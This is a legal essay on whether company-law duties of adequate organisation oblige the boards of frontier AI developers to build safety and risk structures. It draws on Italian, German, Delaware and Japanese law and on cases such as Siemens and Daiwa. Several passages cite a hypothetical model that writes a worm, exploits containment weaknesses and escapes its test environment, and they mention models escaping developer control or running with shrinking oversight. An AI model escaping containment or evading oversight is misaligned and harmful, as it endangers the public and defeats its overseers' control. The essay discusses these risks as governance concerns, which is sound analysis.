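# Directors' duties to build adequate risk structures at frontier AI developers

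## What is a duty of organisational adequacy, and which AI companies could it bind?

A duty of organisational adequacy is a director's legal duty to set up and maintain internal structures fit for the company's size, activity and risks. These structures mostly consist of staff assigned to look for problems, scheduled reports to the company's leadership, and someone with the authority to stop work. Italian, German and Japanese company law each contain a version of the duty. Courts in Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, have developed a narrower one. Lawyers developed these rules for banks, factories and food producers. Whether they also require the boards of leading AI companies to maintain safety and risk-management processes is a newer question that courts have hardly addressed.

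Company law allows a board to choose a dangerous business. Directors of airlines and chemical makers do nothing wrong merely by accepting that aircraft sometimes crash and tanks sometimes leak. The law is less clear on whether directors may run such a business without the means of knowing when it goes wrong. Most people would say they may not, but the rules that protect a board's freedom to take risks can also protect a board that made very little effort to learn about those risks.

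### What directors owe, and to whom

A company is a legal person, separate from its shareholders and employees. The board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest commitments and supervises management. It does not run the business day to day, and most of the information it sees comes from managers. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, reports that the Federal Court of Australia, in a recent judgment, called analysing and understanding this information "a core function of a board" and did not accept its volume as an excuse for directors.

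Directors owe the company two main duties, care and loyalty. The duty of care requires diligence. In Delaware, directors must inform themselves before a decision "of all material information reasonably available to them". Petrin quotes this formula from *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which a board had approved the sale of its company after a two-hour meeting with almost no papers on the company's value. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company and not for private gain. Boards have routines for handling conflicts of interest. For example, Meta's board approved a new class of non-voting shares and a related agreement with its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, in October 2026, after a special committee of disinterested and independent directors had reviewed the share plan, according to Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026).

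Under the business judgment rule, courts do not judge the wisdom of decisions that directors made on proper information, in good faith and without a personal stake. The usual justification is that judges are poor at running businesses and that hindsight makes failed ventures look reckless. Directors who feared liability for each loss would also take fewer risks than shareholders want, since shareholders can spread their money over many companies.

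Directors owe these duties to the company, so the claim for a breach belongs to the company. The board normally decides whether the company sues, and directors rarely choose to sue themselves. A shareholder can instead bring a derivative suit in the company's name, in Delaware usually after showing that asking the board to sue would have been pointless. Any money the directors pay goes to the company, and the shareholder gains only through the value of the shares. Someone the company has injured who is not a shareholder cannot bring a derivative suit.

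### A bad decision and a missing structure

Suppose two companies each release an AI model that later helps someone culture a dangerous virus. Company A's directors had asked for tests of that ability, read the results, heard from a scientist who disagreed with the release, and wrongly decided that the safeguards would hold. At company B, nobody tested for it, worried researchers had no way to reach the directors, and the directors never discussed the subject. A court would probably not hold A's directors liable, because the business judgment rule protects the judgement they made. B's directors made no such judgement for the rule to protect. The complaint against them is that, in the months before the release, they failed to set up the testing and reporting they needed to judge it.

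The distinction quickly becomes unclear, though. If B's directors had considered the matter for twenty minutes and settled on one part-time tester, they could claim business judgment for that decision about structure. Legal systems differ most on how closely a court may review the quality of a structure once one exists, and much of what "adequate" could mean for an AI company depends on this.

OpenAI has one of the more elaborate risk structures in the industry. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists its main features. A Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and it can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair is not a director of the operating company but observes its board meetings and receives everything its directors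 regularly receive, plus any other information they get on safety and security. OpenAI accepted these terms so that Delaware's attorney general would not object to its corporate reorganisation. Only general law could impose a similar structure on a competitor that made no such agreement.

### Danger before there is a product

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or very large economic damage from an AI system. Some of that risk arises before the developer sells anything. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers prompt a new model to write a sophisticated computer worm to measure what the model can do. The worm exploits a weakness in the company's containment measures, escapes the test environment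 and spreads to millions of machines.

Other risks can arise before a model is released. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points to the theft of a model by people who want help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also warns that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, with wide permissions and shrinking human oversight, where no outside regulator can see them. A rule that starts to apply at release would miss these risks, but a duty concerning the company's internal organisation would cover them because directors owe it from the day the company exists.

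### Which law governs which developer

Directors' duties are governed by the law of the state or country where the company is incorporated. American lawyers call this the internal affairs doctrine. Many European countries apply a similar rule, although some have traditionally applied the law of the place from which managers actually run the company. In the United States, the location of a company's headquarters, data centres and customers does not affect which law governs these duties. For example, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI undertook to keep its headquarters in California, but subject to its boards' duties "under Delaware law".

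OpenAI's business sits in a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the corporation's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company can generally elect a majority of its board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026). xAI, which develops the Grok models, became part of the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) gives Texas as its state of incorporation. Meta (2026) presented a model called Muse Wonder as its first frontier model when it reported its third-quarter results.

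| Developer | Legal form | Place of incorporation | Law governing directors' duties | Filing or official document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit parent | Delaware (both) | Delaware | California Attorney General; Delaware Department of Justice |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Delaware | Delaware | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Business corporation | Delaware | Delaware | None cited |
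| Meta | Business corporation | Delaware | Delaware | Meta, October 2026 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Business corporation | Texas | Texas | SpaceX, third quarter of 2026 |
| Mistral AI | Simplified joint-stock company (SAS) | France | France | None cited |
| DeepSeek | Limited liability company | China | China | None cited |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Exempted company | Cayman Islands | Cayman Islands | None cited |

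For Alphabet, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba the table gives the commonly reported legal form, without a filing to confirm it.

Few leading developers are incorporated in the countries with the most explicit adequacy duties. No company in the table is Italian, German or Japanese. Four of the five American companies come under Delaware law, where judges created the relevant duty and kept it narrow. Texas courts may look to Delaware decisions but do not have to follow them. A company can also change the law that governs its directors by reincorporating elsewhere, as SpaceX did when it moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so a state that made its duty much stricter might lose some of the companies it wanted to bind.

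Subsidiaries reduce this mismatch only slightly. The managers of an American developer's German subsidiary owe their duties under German law, but managers of a sales office in Munich do not decide which models the company trains in San Francisco. Google DeepMind is a more interesting case because it does much of its research in London, and the UK Companies Act requires directors of British companies to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. Even so, the American parent probably makes the most important decisions, such as how much to spend on training and when to release a model.

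Unusual voting arrangements make the legal duties matter more at these companies than elsewhere. Shareholders can ordinarily vote out a board they distrust, but at OpenAI that power belongs to the nonprofit. At SpaceX, a special class of shares elects a majority of the directors, and the company warned investors in its *Form S-1* (2026) that Elon Musk would control that choice as long as he held most of the class's votes. An outside shareholder who thinks the directors have neglected safety can only try to persuade them, sell the shares, or sue.

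### The company's own liability to its victims

A director's duty to the company differs from the company's liability in tort, the law of compensation for wrongful injury. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger, even without a contract. In the example of the escaped worm, the owners of the infected machines could sue the developer for negligence, and the developer would pay them from its own funds. The directors would normally pay nothing. A shareholder might then try to recover the company's loss from the directors, arguing that they had never arranged for anyone to tell them about containment. If that suit succeeded, the money would go to the company, not to the owners of the machines.

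Negligence and Delaware's duty of oversight also have different standards of fault. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and following industry custom is not a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a tugboat fell short of the standard because it had no working radio receiver to pick up storm warnings, although tugs commonly sailed without one. The court weighed the price of a radio against the value of the lost cargo. The case is a precedent for holding an enterprise at fault because it lacked an inexpensive way to learn about danger. Kierans and colleagues argue on this basis that voluntary AI safety standards already count in court as evidence of what a reasonable developer does. A breach of Delaware's duty of oversight requires bad faith, which means knowingly failing to do one's duty. A court could therefore find a developer negligent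 for lacking controls without finding its directors in breach of their duty of oversight.

Tort law deals poorly with catastrophes. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so the prospect of damages gives it no financial reason to guard against harm beyond that amount. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they find such liability unfair or undesirable, and that victims may struggle to link an injury to a particular model. Suing directors would compensate victims even less well, because directors have far less money than their companies. An organisational duty is appealing because it requires directors to build risk structures before anything has gone wrong, even if a court is unlikely to examine those structures until afterwards.

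The two bodies of law also influence each other. Petrin argues that judgments against companies for harm done by algorithms will gradually shape what directors must watch for. After an American jury found Meta and YouTube liable for deliberately addictive design, the Harvard law professor John Coates asked how the boards of Meta and Alphabet would respond to the verdict, since Delaware directors may not ignore clear warnings. This process works well for harms that have already produced victims and verdicts, but much less well for a catastrophe that has not happened. Petrin concedes that directors may find it hard to foresee AI harms that have yet to occur, and nearly all the litigation he surveys concerns systems already in use, such as chatbots, hiring software and self-driving cars.

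### Three routes to a binding duty

One source of the duty is statute in civil-law countries, where legislatures write the main rules of company law into codes. Italy's Civil Code requires those who run companies to set up an organisation adequate to the nature and size of the business, and Germany's Stock Corporation Act requires a system for detecting early any developments that threaten the company's survival. A court applying such a text can start from the word "adequate" and work out what it means for a company that trains frontier models. The table shows the drawback of relying on these statutes.

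Judges can also derive the duty from directors' general obligations, as they did in Delaware. *Directors' duties and AI regulation* (2024), an article in the *Griffith Law Review*, argues for this approach because directors' duties are flexible enough to adjust to changing social attitudes, and courts have long experience of reconstructing what happened inside opaque organisations. But that flexibility makes it hard for a board to know today how many safety staff it needs. Petrin found almost no judicial guidance on what directors owe in relation to AI, and as of May 2026 nobody had tested Delaware's oversight duty in that context.

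The remaining route is the law on compliance programmes, meaning the policies, staff, training, reporting lines and checks that a company uses to prevent and detect breaches of law. Some statutes require such a programme. Elsewhere, prosecutors and courts treat a company more leniently if it had a good one. These rules apply to the company and reach directors indirectly, because the board must ensure that the company obeys the law. They also depend on there being a law to comply with, and until recently hardly any law addressed catastrophic AI risk.

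A developer's statutory duties can reinforce its directors' duties under company law. A safety framework states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. If a statute requires the developer to publish and follow one, the developer needs a compliance programme to carry it out. A Delaware board that knowingly ignored reports of violations would then be ignoring breaches of law, and a shareholder would have a much stronger claim than if the complaint were that the board had misjudged a risk.

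## What do Italian and German law require when they demand adequate organisation?

Since March 2019, article 2086 of Italy's Civil Code has required anyone who runs a business through a company to set up an organisational, administrative and accounting structure "adequate to the nature and size of the enterprise". The structure must help the company detect a crisis in time, and the company must then act without delay to overcome it. German law starts from a narrower duty to detect threats to the company's survival early, but courts have derived a broader organisational duty from the board's general duties. Neither legislature had dangerous AI models in mind. Italian judges have mostly used article 2086 against companies with missing budgets and unreliable accounts, and the leading German judgment concerns bribery.

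### Who must build what under the Italian Civil Code

The idea of adequacy entered Italian company law in 1998, in a rule for listed companies. *Le mobili frontiere degli assetti adeguati* (Meruzzi, 2026) traces its spread to all joint-stock companies in 2003, to charities and social enterprises in 2017 and to almost every collectively run business in 2019. According to *Dagli assetti organizzativi alla responsabilità degli organi sociali nel Codice della crisi* (Rossi, 2023), the 2003 reform only spelled out what any diligent business owner would have done anyway.

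Under article 2381, the executive directors must ensure that the structure is adequate, and the full board assesses it using the information they provide. Article 2403 requires the board of statutory auditors, an internal supervisory body that traditionally sits alongside the board of directors in Italian joint-stock companies, to check that the structure is adequate and works in practice. Shareholders have no power to design the structure themselves.

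Article 2392 makes directors jointly liable to the company for damage caused by failing to perform their duties with the diligence that their office and particular skills require. A non-executive director is liable for failing to act after learning of harmful facts, but not for every failing of the executives.

A reform that took effect on 29 April 2026 rewrote much of this part of the Code (Bauco, De Luca and colleagues, 2026, *Il decreto di attuazione della Legge Capitali*). Rules common to all joint-stock companies now come first, followed by a separate block for each of the three governance models that Italian law offers, according to the national council of notaries, the Consiglio Nazionale del Notariato (2026). The court decisions discussed below all applied the earlier text. Article 2086 remains the general rule, and Morelli (2026) relied on it in July 2026 as binding on every company,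 in *Intelligenza artificiale e corporate governance*.

Meruzzi calls "adequate" a general clause, a deliberately open standard that judges fill in case by case. They can draw on management science, sector regulation, good practice recorded in professional guidance and governance codes, and technical standards such as those of ISO, the international standards body. On this view, once a court uses one of these sources to judge adequacy, a director who ignores it breaches a legal duty and not just a recommendation.

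For AI, a voluntary standard on testing models for dangerous abilities, or the safety frameworks that leading developers already publish, could become evidence of what an adequate structure contains. The lack of a standard would not necessarily protect a developer. Meruzzi cites a 2020 environmental case on corporate criminal liability in which the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, held that the absence of guidelines did not by itself excuse a company from organising itself to prevent offences.

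"Size" is the easier of the two statutory criteria, since nobody expects a bakery with ten employees to have an internal audit department. "Nature" covers the sector and, in Meruzzi's reading, how far the business is exposed to risks of various kinds. The two can conflict at a frontier developer, because a company with a few hundred staff can train a model that could do enormous harm. The statute joins the criteria with "and", so a small headcount should not excuse a structure that ignores the danger of the work. It might still affect the form of the structure, since a small laboratory could reasonably have one experienced person reporting directly to the board where a large one would need a department.

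Meruzzi also separates the design of a structure from its operation, and gives operation more weight. A company with good documents that nobody follows is in breach, as a developer would be if it published a detailed safety framework and then skipped the tests it described. A company whose procedures work but are unwritten mostly has trouble proving that it has them.

### What Italian courts have found inadequate

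The Cagliari court's ruling of 19 January 2022 contains one of the most detailed lists of defects. The company had an outdated organisation chart, no written job descriptions, no cash budget, no business plan and no system for managing and monitoring its main risks. A few people held information essential to the business. The court treated these defects together as a serious irregularity, even though the company was financially sound.

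Other courts have reasoned in the same way. Meruzzi groups Cagliari with rulings from Catania in February 2023 and Catanzaro in February 2024, in which the courts emphasised that healthy companies are best able to afford a proper structure. A company near insolvency has little money left to build one. The same argument would apply with some force to an AI developer that has raised billions from investors and says it is too early to hire people to look for problems.

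The remedies vary, but most of these cases arose under article 2409, which lets a court step in when serious irregularities may harm the company.

- On 18 October 2019 the Milan court, by the usual account of the case, removed the management of a company that had neither noticed its own crisis nor reacted to it, and appointed a judicial administrator.
- In July 2020 the same court approved a milder measure and set directors a deadline for adopting rules on how the board would handle conflicts of interest.
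- In April 2024 the Venice court accepted that a lack of organisation justified removing a director by interim order. The company's records were too poor to give a coherent picture of its affairs.

A February 2024 ruling from Milan comes closer to what an AI developer would need. The court said that an adequate structure must include an internal audit function, meaning staff who check other departments and report what they find. It added that this function did not relieve the statutory auditors of their own duty to supervise and react.

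All of these disputes concerned money, records or board procedure. The missing risk-monitoring system in the Cagliari case came closest to a safety defect, but it was one item in a long list. An Italian judge asked to find a company's structure inadequate because it could not detect a dangerous model could rely on the statute's general wording, but would have no close precedent.

### Can a judge second-guess the structure a board chose?

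Italian lawyers agree that directors must organise the company but disagree about who decides whether the organisation is adequate. Rossi sets out both views. On the first view, article 2086 creates a specific legal duty, and the business judgment rule cannot protect a breach of law. The judge should therefore compare the structure with the nature and size of the business and hold the directors responsible if it is inadequate. On the second, organising a company is part of managing it, so the business judgment rule applies. Directors would then be liable only if they made an uninformed or wholly irrational choice of structure or broke some other rule.

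Most trial courts take the second view. The Rome court did so on 15 September 2020, when it closed a proceeding under article 2409. It reasoned that the law does not fix the content of the duty in advance. What a company needs depends on the business and the moment, so directors must have some freedom, and their organisational choices remain a question of managerial merit. A doctoral thesis at Luiss University, *Assetti adeguati nelle società di capitali e deficit organizzativo*, gives this approach some doctrinal support by treating adequacy as an expression of the general duty of diligence rather than a new, separate standard.

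Rossi agrees with the Rome court, mainly for economic reasons. Outside regulated sectors such as banking, no manual matches structures to companies. Money that a company spends on a monitoring system is unavailable for research or sales. Directors who feared that a judge would later find their controls inadequate might build excessive ones at the expense of everything else. In a footnote he concedes that the economic argument could also support the opposite conclusion, since weak organisation destroys the resources of those who deal with a failing company, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

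The worry about excessive controls is weaker for a frontier developer than for an ordinary firm. It rests on the premise that a company bears most of the losses from organising itself badly and can therefore be trusted to find a sensible balance. In a catastrophe, outsiders would bear most of the harm. A board that considered only the company's own losses would probably spend too little on controls, and a judge who deferred to the board's calculation would not correct that.

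Italy's Court of Cassation took an intermediate position in November 2021. Directors who adopt no organisational measures at all are always liable. If they have adopted a structure, the business judgment rule applies, but the court checks whether the structure was proportionate and reasonable. This seems stricter than asking only whether the choice was irrational. The ruling came from the court's tax section, so company-law judges may give it less weight than a judgment in a suit against directors.

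Rossi rejects this exception, which the Rome court had already suggested in 2020. He argues that a company with no organisational measures at all is imaginary, because company law itself prescribes a board, meetings, information for directors and accounts. A company that lacked all of these would be breaking those rules anyway. Taken literally, the exception would almost never apply, and it would not cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind or any other serious developer, since they all have accounts and managers.

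Meruzzi's version of the exception is more useful. He would withdraw the protection when directors never considered whether the structure was adequate, or did so only as a formality. A court can apply that test to one risk at a time. If a developer has excellent accounts and payroll controls but its directors have never discussed whether its next model could help someone make a pathogen, they have made no judgement on that risk for a court to respect.

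The choice between these approaches determines the outcome of the cases from the previous section. Suppose a developer suffers a large loss caused by one of its models, after its board has behaved in one of the following ways.

| What the board did | If courts review adequacy in full | Under the Cassation's 2021 test | If the business judgment rule always applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never considered whether the model could help make a pathogen | Liable | Liable if the judge treats an unexamined risk as a missing structure | Liable only for releasing the model without proper information |
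| Discussed it for twenty minutes and hired one part-time tester | The judge decides whether one tester was enough | The judge asks whether one tester was proportionate and reasonable | Protected unless the choice was uninformed or wholly irrational |
| Compared several testing programmes with expert advice and chose one that missed the danger | Possibly liable | Probably protected | Protected |

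Only the middle row produces real disagreement, and it is likely to be the most common situation. Companies that train advanced models usually have a safety team, but people argue about whether it is large enough, whether it has enough time before a release, and whether its objections reach anyone who can stop the release.

Meruzzi gives an example that closely fits the last row. Directors compare several devices that can prevent a certain kind of environmental accident, each with different weaknesses. They choose the one that best guards against the most likely accidents, perhaps at a higher price. Then an unlikely event occurs that a rejected device could have stopped but the chosen one could not. Meruzzi would protect the directors because their choice was reasonable when they made it. An AI developer could make the same defence if it spent its safety budget on preventing theft, after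 a real comparison of the options, and then had an accident in testing.

Proving liability is also harder than finding a defect. According to Meruzzi, a claimant must identify the specific organisational rule that the directors broke, the conduct that broke it, the damage and the causal link. A claimant who alleged that a developer's safety structure was inadequate would have to specify, for instance, that an adequate structure included testing by people independent of the development team, and show that such testing would have prevented the loss.

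Rossi is especially doubtful about causation. He argues that damage normally results from a management decision and that a poor structure is only a distant cause. Directors who decided without the necessary information are liable for that, whatever the state of the structure, and if they obtained the information some other way, a better structure would have made no difference. He thinks the organisational claim is useful mainly for extending liability from the executives who took the decision to the non-executives and statutory auditors who tolerated the structure behind it.

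That argument works for a release, which somebody decides on, but less well for accidents. If a model escapes its test environment or thieves copy its weights, no director decided to let it happen. The missing alarm or access control may then be the nearest cause that anyone can attribute to the board.

### Does the "nature of the enterprise" include danger to other people?

The strongest textual argument for a broad duty is the word "also" in Article 2086, which requires a structure that is adequate "also" for the timely detection of a crisis. Meruzzi infers that detecting a crisis is one purpose among several and that the duty extends to every area of the company's operations. He expressly mentions environmental risks, cyber risks and injuries at work.

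Meruzzi goes further and argues that injured outsiders could sue. Article 2395 of the Code lets individual shareholders and third parties claim against directors who have harmed them directly. Meruzzi thinks it could be used by people harmed by pollution that an adequate structure would have prevented, or by workers hurt because nobody had organised accident prevention. His best precedent is a 2019 Cassation ruling about a cheque that a bank mislaid for about ten days. By the time the cheque turned up, the account no longer held enough money to pay it. The court held the bank liable to the payee in tort because it had not organised its branches to handle cheques in proper order. The ruling shows that bad organisation can wrong an outsider, but it made the bank liable rather than its directors, and the extension to directors' personal liability is Meruzzi's own argument.

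The case for a narrow duty starts from insolvency law. Under Article 3 of Italy's Crisis Code, as amended in 2022, a company's structures must be able to detect financial imbalances, show whether the company can carry its debts for at least the next twelve months, and pick up specific warning signs, such as wages at least thirty days overdue that exceed half the monthly payroll. Rossi complains that this turned a broad standard into a meagre rule, and he thinks lawyers should keep arguing that adequacy means more. He also predicts that directors accused of inadequate organisation will reply that their structure could detect everything on the statutory list. A well-funded AI developer could meet these requirements with a decent accounting department and no safety staff.

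An October 2025 draft of the capital markets reform provides another argument for a narrow duty, though the argument seems weak. The draft, which Abriani (2026) discusses in *Vigilanza del collegio sindacale sulla adozione dell'intelligenza artificiale*, would have required automated control tools to suit the company's nature and size "and the risks to which it is exposed". Article 2086 lacks those last words, so one could argue that the drafters mention risk when they mean it. But legislators often repeat an idea for emphasis, and the phrase in any case refers to risks to the company.

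On balance, the broader reading is more convincing. The narrower one would leave the word "also" with no effect, and article 2086 is among the Code's general rules on enterprise rather than in the insolvency legislation. A chemical company that monitored its overdue invoices but not its tanks would also hardly have a structure adequate to its nature, and an AI developer is in a similar position. However, directors owe the duty under article 2392 to the company, so danger to outsiders most clearly counts when it could expose the company to damages, a ban or the loss of its customers. It is much less certain whether directors must guard against harm to outsiders that would never affect the company, and Italian courts have not had to decide this.

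Professional guidance has begun to fill in what adequacy means for AI. In December 2025 the national council of Italian accountants published CNDCEC's *Linee guida di vigilanza del collegio sindacale sulla adozione dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), which advises the statutory auditors of listed companies on supervising the adoption of AI. Where a company uses AI more than occasionally, the guidelines recommend a policy that the board formally approves. They also recommend:

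- an inventory of AI systems and a risk register, with a named person and a deadline for dealing with each serious risk;
- validation of models, including by independent people, and simulated attacks on them;
- human power to override or shut down a system, and double approval for important decisions;
- incident procedures, an analysis of causes afterwards and reports to the board when something goes wrong.

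In one of the worked examples, a manufacturer uses AI to control its plant, and attackers manipulate the system's input data. The software detects an anomaly, but the company reacts late because nobody has decided who handles such an emergency. The organisational remedy is to define roles, record anomalies, rehearse attacks and carry out follow-up audits.

These guidelines concern companies that use AI, not companies that build frontier models. Their list of risks covers inaccurate output, bias, data protection, dependence on suppliers and loss of reputation, but not a model that helps someone make a weapon or escapes its developer's control. CNDCEC also states that the guidelines create no new legal obligations and that omitting one suggested step should not count as a breach by the auditors. Still, if an insurer needs independent validation of the model that handles its claims and the power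 to shut it down, it would be odd to require less of a company that trained a far more powerful model. A court deciding what article 2086 requires could reasonably use the guidelines as a minimum.

Adequacy does not always favour caution, though. Morelli expects that a medium-sized or large company without an efficient AI system may soon count as inadequately organised, because its competitors will have better tools for running the business and managing risk. The same legal provision could give ordinary companies a reason to buy AI quickly and developers a reason to slow down and test it.

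### The German duty to detect threats to survival

A German stock corporation has a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the management board. Section 91(2) of the Stock Corporation Act, added in 1998, requires the management board to take suitable measures, in particular to set up a monitoring system, so that it detects early any developments that threaten the company's continued existence. The government's explanation of the bill gave examples: unusually risky transactions, accounting errors and breaches of law with a serious effect on the company's finances.

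The duty has some practical effect. In 2007 the Munich Regional Court set aside a shareholders' vote approving the management board's work because the board had not documented its early-warning system. At listed companies, the external auditor must examine whether the board has taken the required measures and whether the monitoring system can serve its purpose. Accountants rather than engineers carry out this check, so they are more likely to notice a missing reporting line than a badly designed model test.

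Section 91(3) goes further, but only for listed companies. The legislature added it in 2021 after the collapse of Wirecard, a payments company whose reported cash turned out not to exist. The subsection requires an internal control system and a risk-management system that are "appropriate and effective" in view of the scope of the business and the company's risk situation. It therefore refers expressly to the company's risks, which Italian lawyers have to read into the word "nature". Because the systems must be "effective", having one that does not work is not enough.

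Section 93 contains the general duty of care and a written business judgment rule. Under that rule, board members do not breach their duty if they could reasonably believe that a business decision was based on adequate information and served the company. The prevailing view is that the rule does not cover whether to have a monitoring system, since the law already requires one. The board does have discretion over what kind to choose. If the company sues, section 93 also requires board members to prove that they took proper care. Members of a German board with no records of how it considered catastrophic risk would therefore have difficulty proving this.

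### The Siemens judgment

The best-known German case on inadequate organisation is the Munich Regional Court's judgment of 10 December 2013. For years, employees of the engineering company Siemens had paid bribes abroad to win contracts, using slush funds and sham consultancy agreements. After the scandal became public, Siemens sued Heinz-Joachim Neubürger, its chief financial officer until 2006, and the court ordered him to pay the company 15 million euros. Most of that sum covered the fees of lawyers who had investigated the bribery.

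Nobody showed that Neubürger had paid bribes, and Siemens was not a company without rules. It had anti-corruption guidelines and compliance staff. The court found the system inadequate for other reasons:

- The management board had not clearly settled which of its members was chiefly responsible for compliance.
- The compliance staff lacked the authority to impose consequences when they found violations.
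- Reports of suspicious payments reached the board repeatedly, and the board neither improved the system nor checked whether earlier measures had worked.

Neubürger could not excuse himself by pointing to his colleagues, because the whole management board was responsible for a functioning compliance system. A member who met resistance had to press the matter and, if necessary, take it to the supervisory board. The system the company needed depended on its type, size and organisation, the rules it had to follow, the countries where it operated and past cases of suspected misconduct.

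The court did not decide whether this duty came from section 91(2) or from the board's general duties of management and care. It reviewed the quality of a structure that already existed, which Italian courts hesitate to do. Neubürger appealed, and the parties settled for 2.5 million euros before a higher court ruled, so the judgment's authority rests on its reasoning and on how widely German lawyers have followed it.

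Each of the three defects has a counterpart at an AI developer: nobody on the board is in charge of catastrophic risk, the safety team cannot delay a release, or reports of containment problems lead to no changes. But the Siemens duty grew out of the board's obligation to keep the company within the law, and bribery is a crime. If no statute forbids training or releasing a dangerous model, a claimant cannot use that reasoning and has to rely instead on the threat to the company's survival.

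### A model failure as a threat to the company

Suppose a German stock corporation trains a frontier model. Its testers find that each new version gives better help with culturing a dangerous virus, while users keep finding ways around the safeguards. That trend is a development in the sense of section 91(2), and the company can observe it before anyone is hurt. If the model later contributed to an epidemic, the company could face claims far beyond its assets, a government ban, criminal investigations and the loss of nearly all its customers, any of which might end it. The board would therefore need someone to measure the ability, a threshold at which results must be reported to the board, and a channel for reporting them.

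Because section 91(2) focuses on the company's survival, a board applying it should also avoid the common mistake of ranking risks by expected loss alone. Suppose a company with equity of 20 billion euros has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing 100 billion euros of damage. The expected annual loss is 100 million euros, so a register sorted by expected loss might list this risk below an ordinary contract dispute. The board should put it near the top, because the damage would be five times the company's equity.

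A board could dispute this conclusion by arguing that one chance in a thousand is too remote, since German commentators often limit the duty to developments that substantially increase the risk of insolvency. Section 91(2) is also mainly a duty to detect threats, while the general duty of care and its business judgment rule govern how the board responds. A board that received alarming test results, discussed them seriously and went ahead might therefore have complied fully with the subsection.

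More fundamentally, the law measures danger by what happens to the company. If victims cannot trace their injuries to a particular model, a problem that van der Merwe and colleagues describe, even very great harm might leave the developer solvent. The same model might also threaten the existence of an independent developer but not of one whose rich parent company could absorb the losses. This objection applies less to Section 91(3) because it refers to the risk situation generally, but that section does not cover unlisted developers.

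Many German companies are limited liability companies (GmbH) rather than stock corporations, and their managers have similar duties under other rules. Since 2021 the statute on corporate restructuring has required these managers to watch continuously for developments that could threaten the company's existence. In 2022 the Nuremberg Higher Regional Court held the managing director of a fuel-card business liable for failing to have a second person check risky transactions, after an employee had let customers run up unpaid bills. The case involved neither bribery nor a listed company, which suggests that German courts will apply organisational duties to ordinary failures of control.

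German guidance on AI, like the Italian, has so far focused on companies that use it. Abriani describes a short paper advising supervisory boards on their own use of AI, which the commission responsible for Germany's corporate governance code published in September 2025. According to the paper, boards need a basic understanding of the technology but not necessarily an AI expert among their members. At a company that trains frontier models, a supervisory board with only a basic understanding would struggle to tell whether the management board's early-warning system could detect risks.

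### French and Chinese company law

Neither France, where Mistral AI is incorporated, nor China, home of DeepSeek, has a general duty as explicit as Italy's. French law makes company managers liable for mismanagement, which could include a serious failure to organise, and since 2019 the Civil Code has required them to consider the social and environmental effects of the business. Mistral's legal form, the simplified joint-stock company, leaves its shareholders largely free to design its internal governance. France's 2017 duty of vigilance law comes closest to a duty to guard against catastrophe, because it requires a plan to prevent serious harm to people's health and safety, but it applies only to groups with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. China's revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, requires directors to take the reasonable care normally expected of a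 manager. Its explicit requirement to establish internal risk controls applies to state-funded companies, so it does not cover DeepSeek, which is private. Chinese law is stricter than German law in making directors personally liable to outsiders whom they injure, intentionally or through gross negligence, in the course of their duties. A Chinese court could regard a complete absence of safety controls at an AI developer as gross negligence, but it would have to reach that result from the general standard of care.

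## Have directors been held liable for failing to prepare for a rare disaster?

Japanese courts have examined this question more closely than any others. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen, or $97 billion, for failing to prepare the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant for the tsunami of March 2011 (Fortune, 2022). The Tokyo High Court cancelled the award in June 2025. The two courts disagreed about how a board should treat a serious but uncertain warning of something that has never happened. American suits over Boeing's crashes and the explosion at a Massey Energy mine ended before trial, so they produced no comparable findings.

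### The duty to build a risk-management system

Japan's rule that directors must construct a risk-management system comes from a September 2000 decision of the Osaka District Court. Shareholders had brought a derivative suit after Toshihide Iguchi, a trader in Daiwa Bank's New York branch, hid losses over eleven years that reached $1.1 billion. *Reconsidering the Importance of Law in Japanese Corporate Governance* (Aronson, 2003) describes how the court divided this duty among directors. The board sets the overall policy. The representative director, who acts for the company and is usually its president, designs the specific controls with the director in charge of each department, and the other directors check that they do so. Directors may rely on the colleague in charge unless special circumstances give them a reason for doubt.

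Daiwa's system was defective because the branch checked its securities by comparing its books with statements from the custodian that held them, but obtained those statements through Iguchi. The court found that three directors who had been in charge of the branch and one statutory auditor had breached their duties. The claimants proved a resulting loss against only one of them, who owed $530 million. A second claim, about concealing the losses from American authorities, brought the total to $775 million across eleven defendants. The court applied an ordinary negligence standard rather than Japan's version of the business judgment rule.

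Aronson's *Learning from Toyota's Troubles* reports that both sides appealed and then settled in December 2001 for 250 million yen, roughly $2 million. The settlement left the findings on liability in place. Aronson's earlier article points out that the court never examined whether Daiwa's board had adopted any overall policy. It presumably had not, since Japanese banks left such controls to their foreign offices, and in theory every director could have been liable for that failure. Under Japanese law, a large AI developer whose board had never adopted a policy on catastrophic risk could face the same claim.

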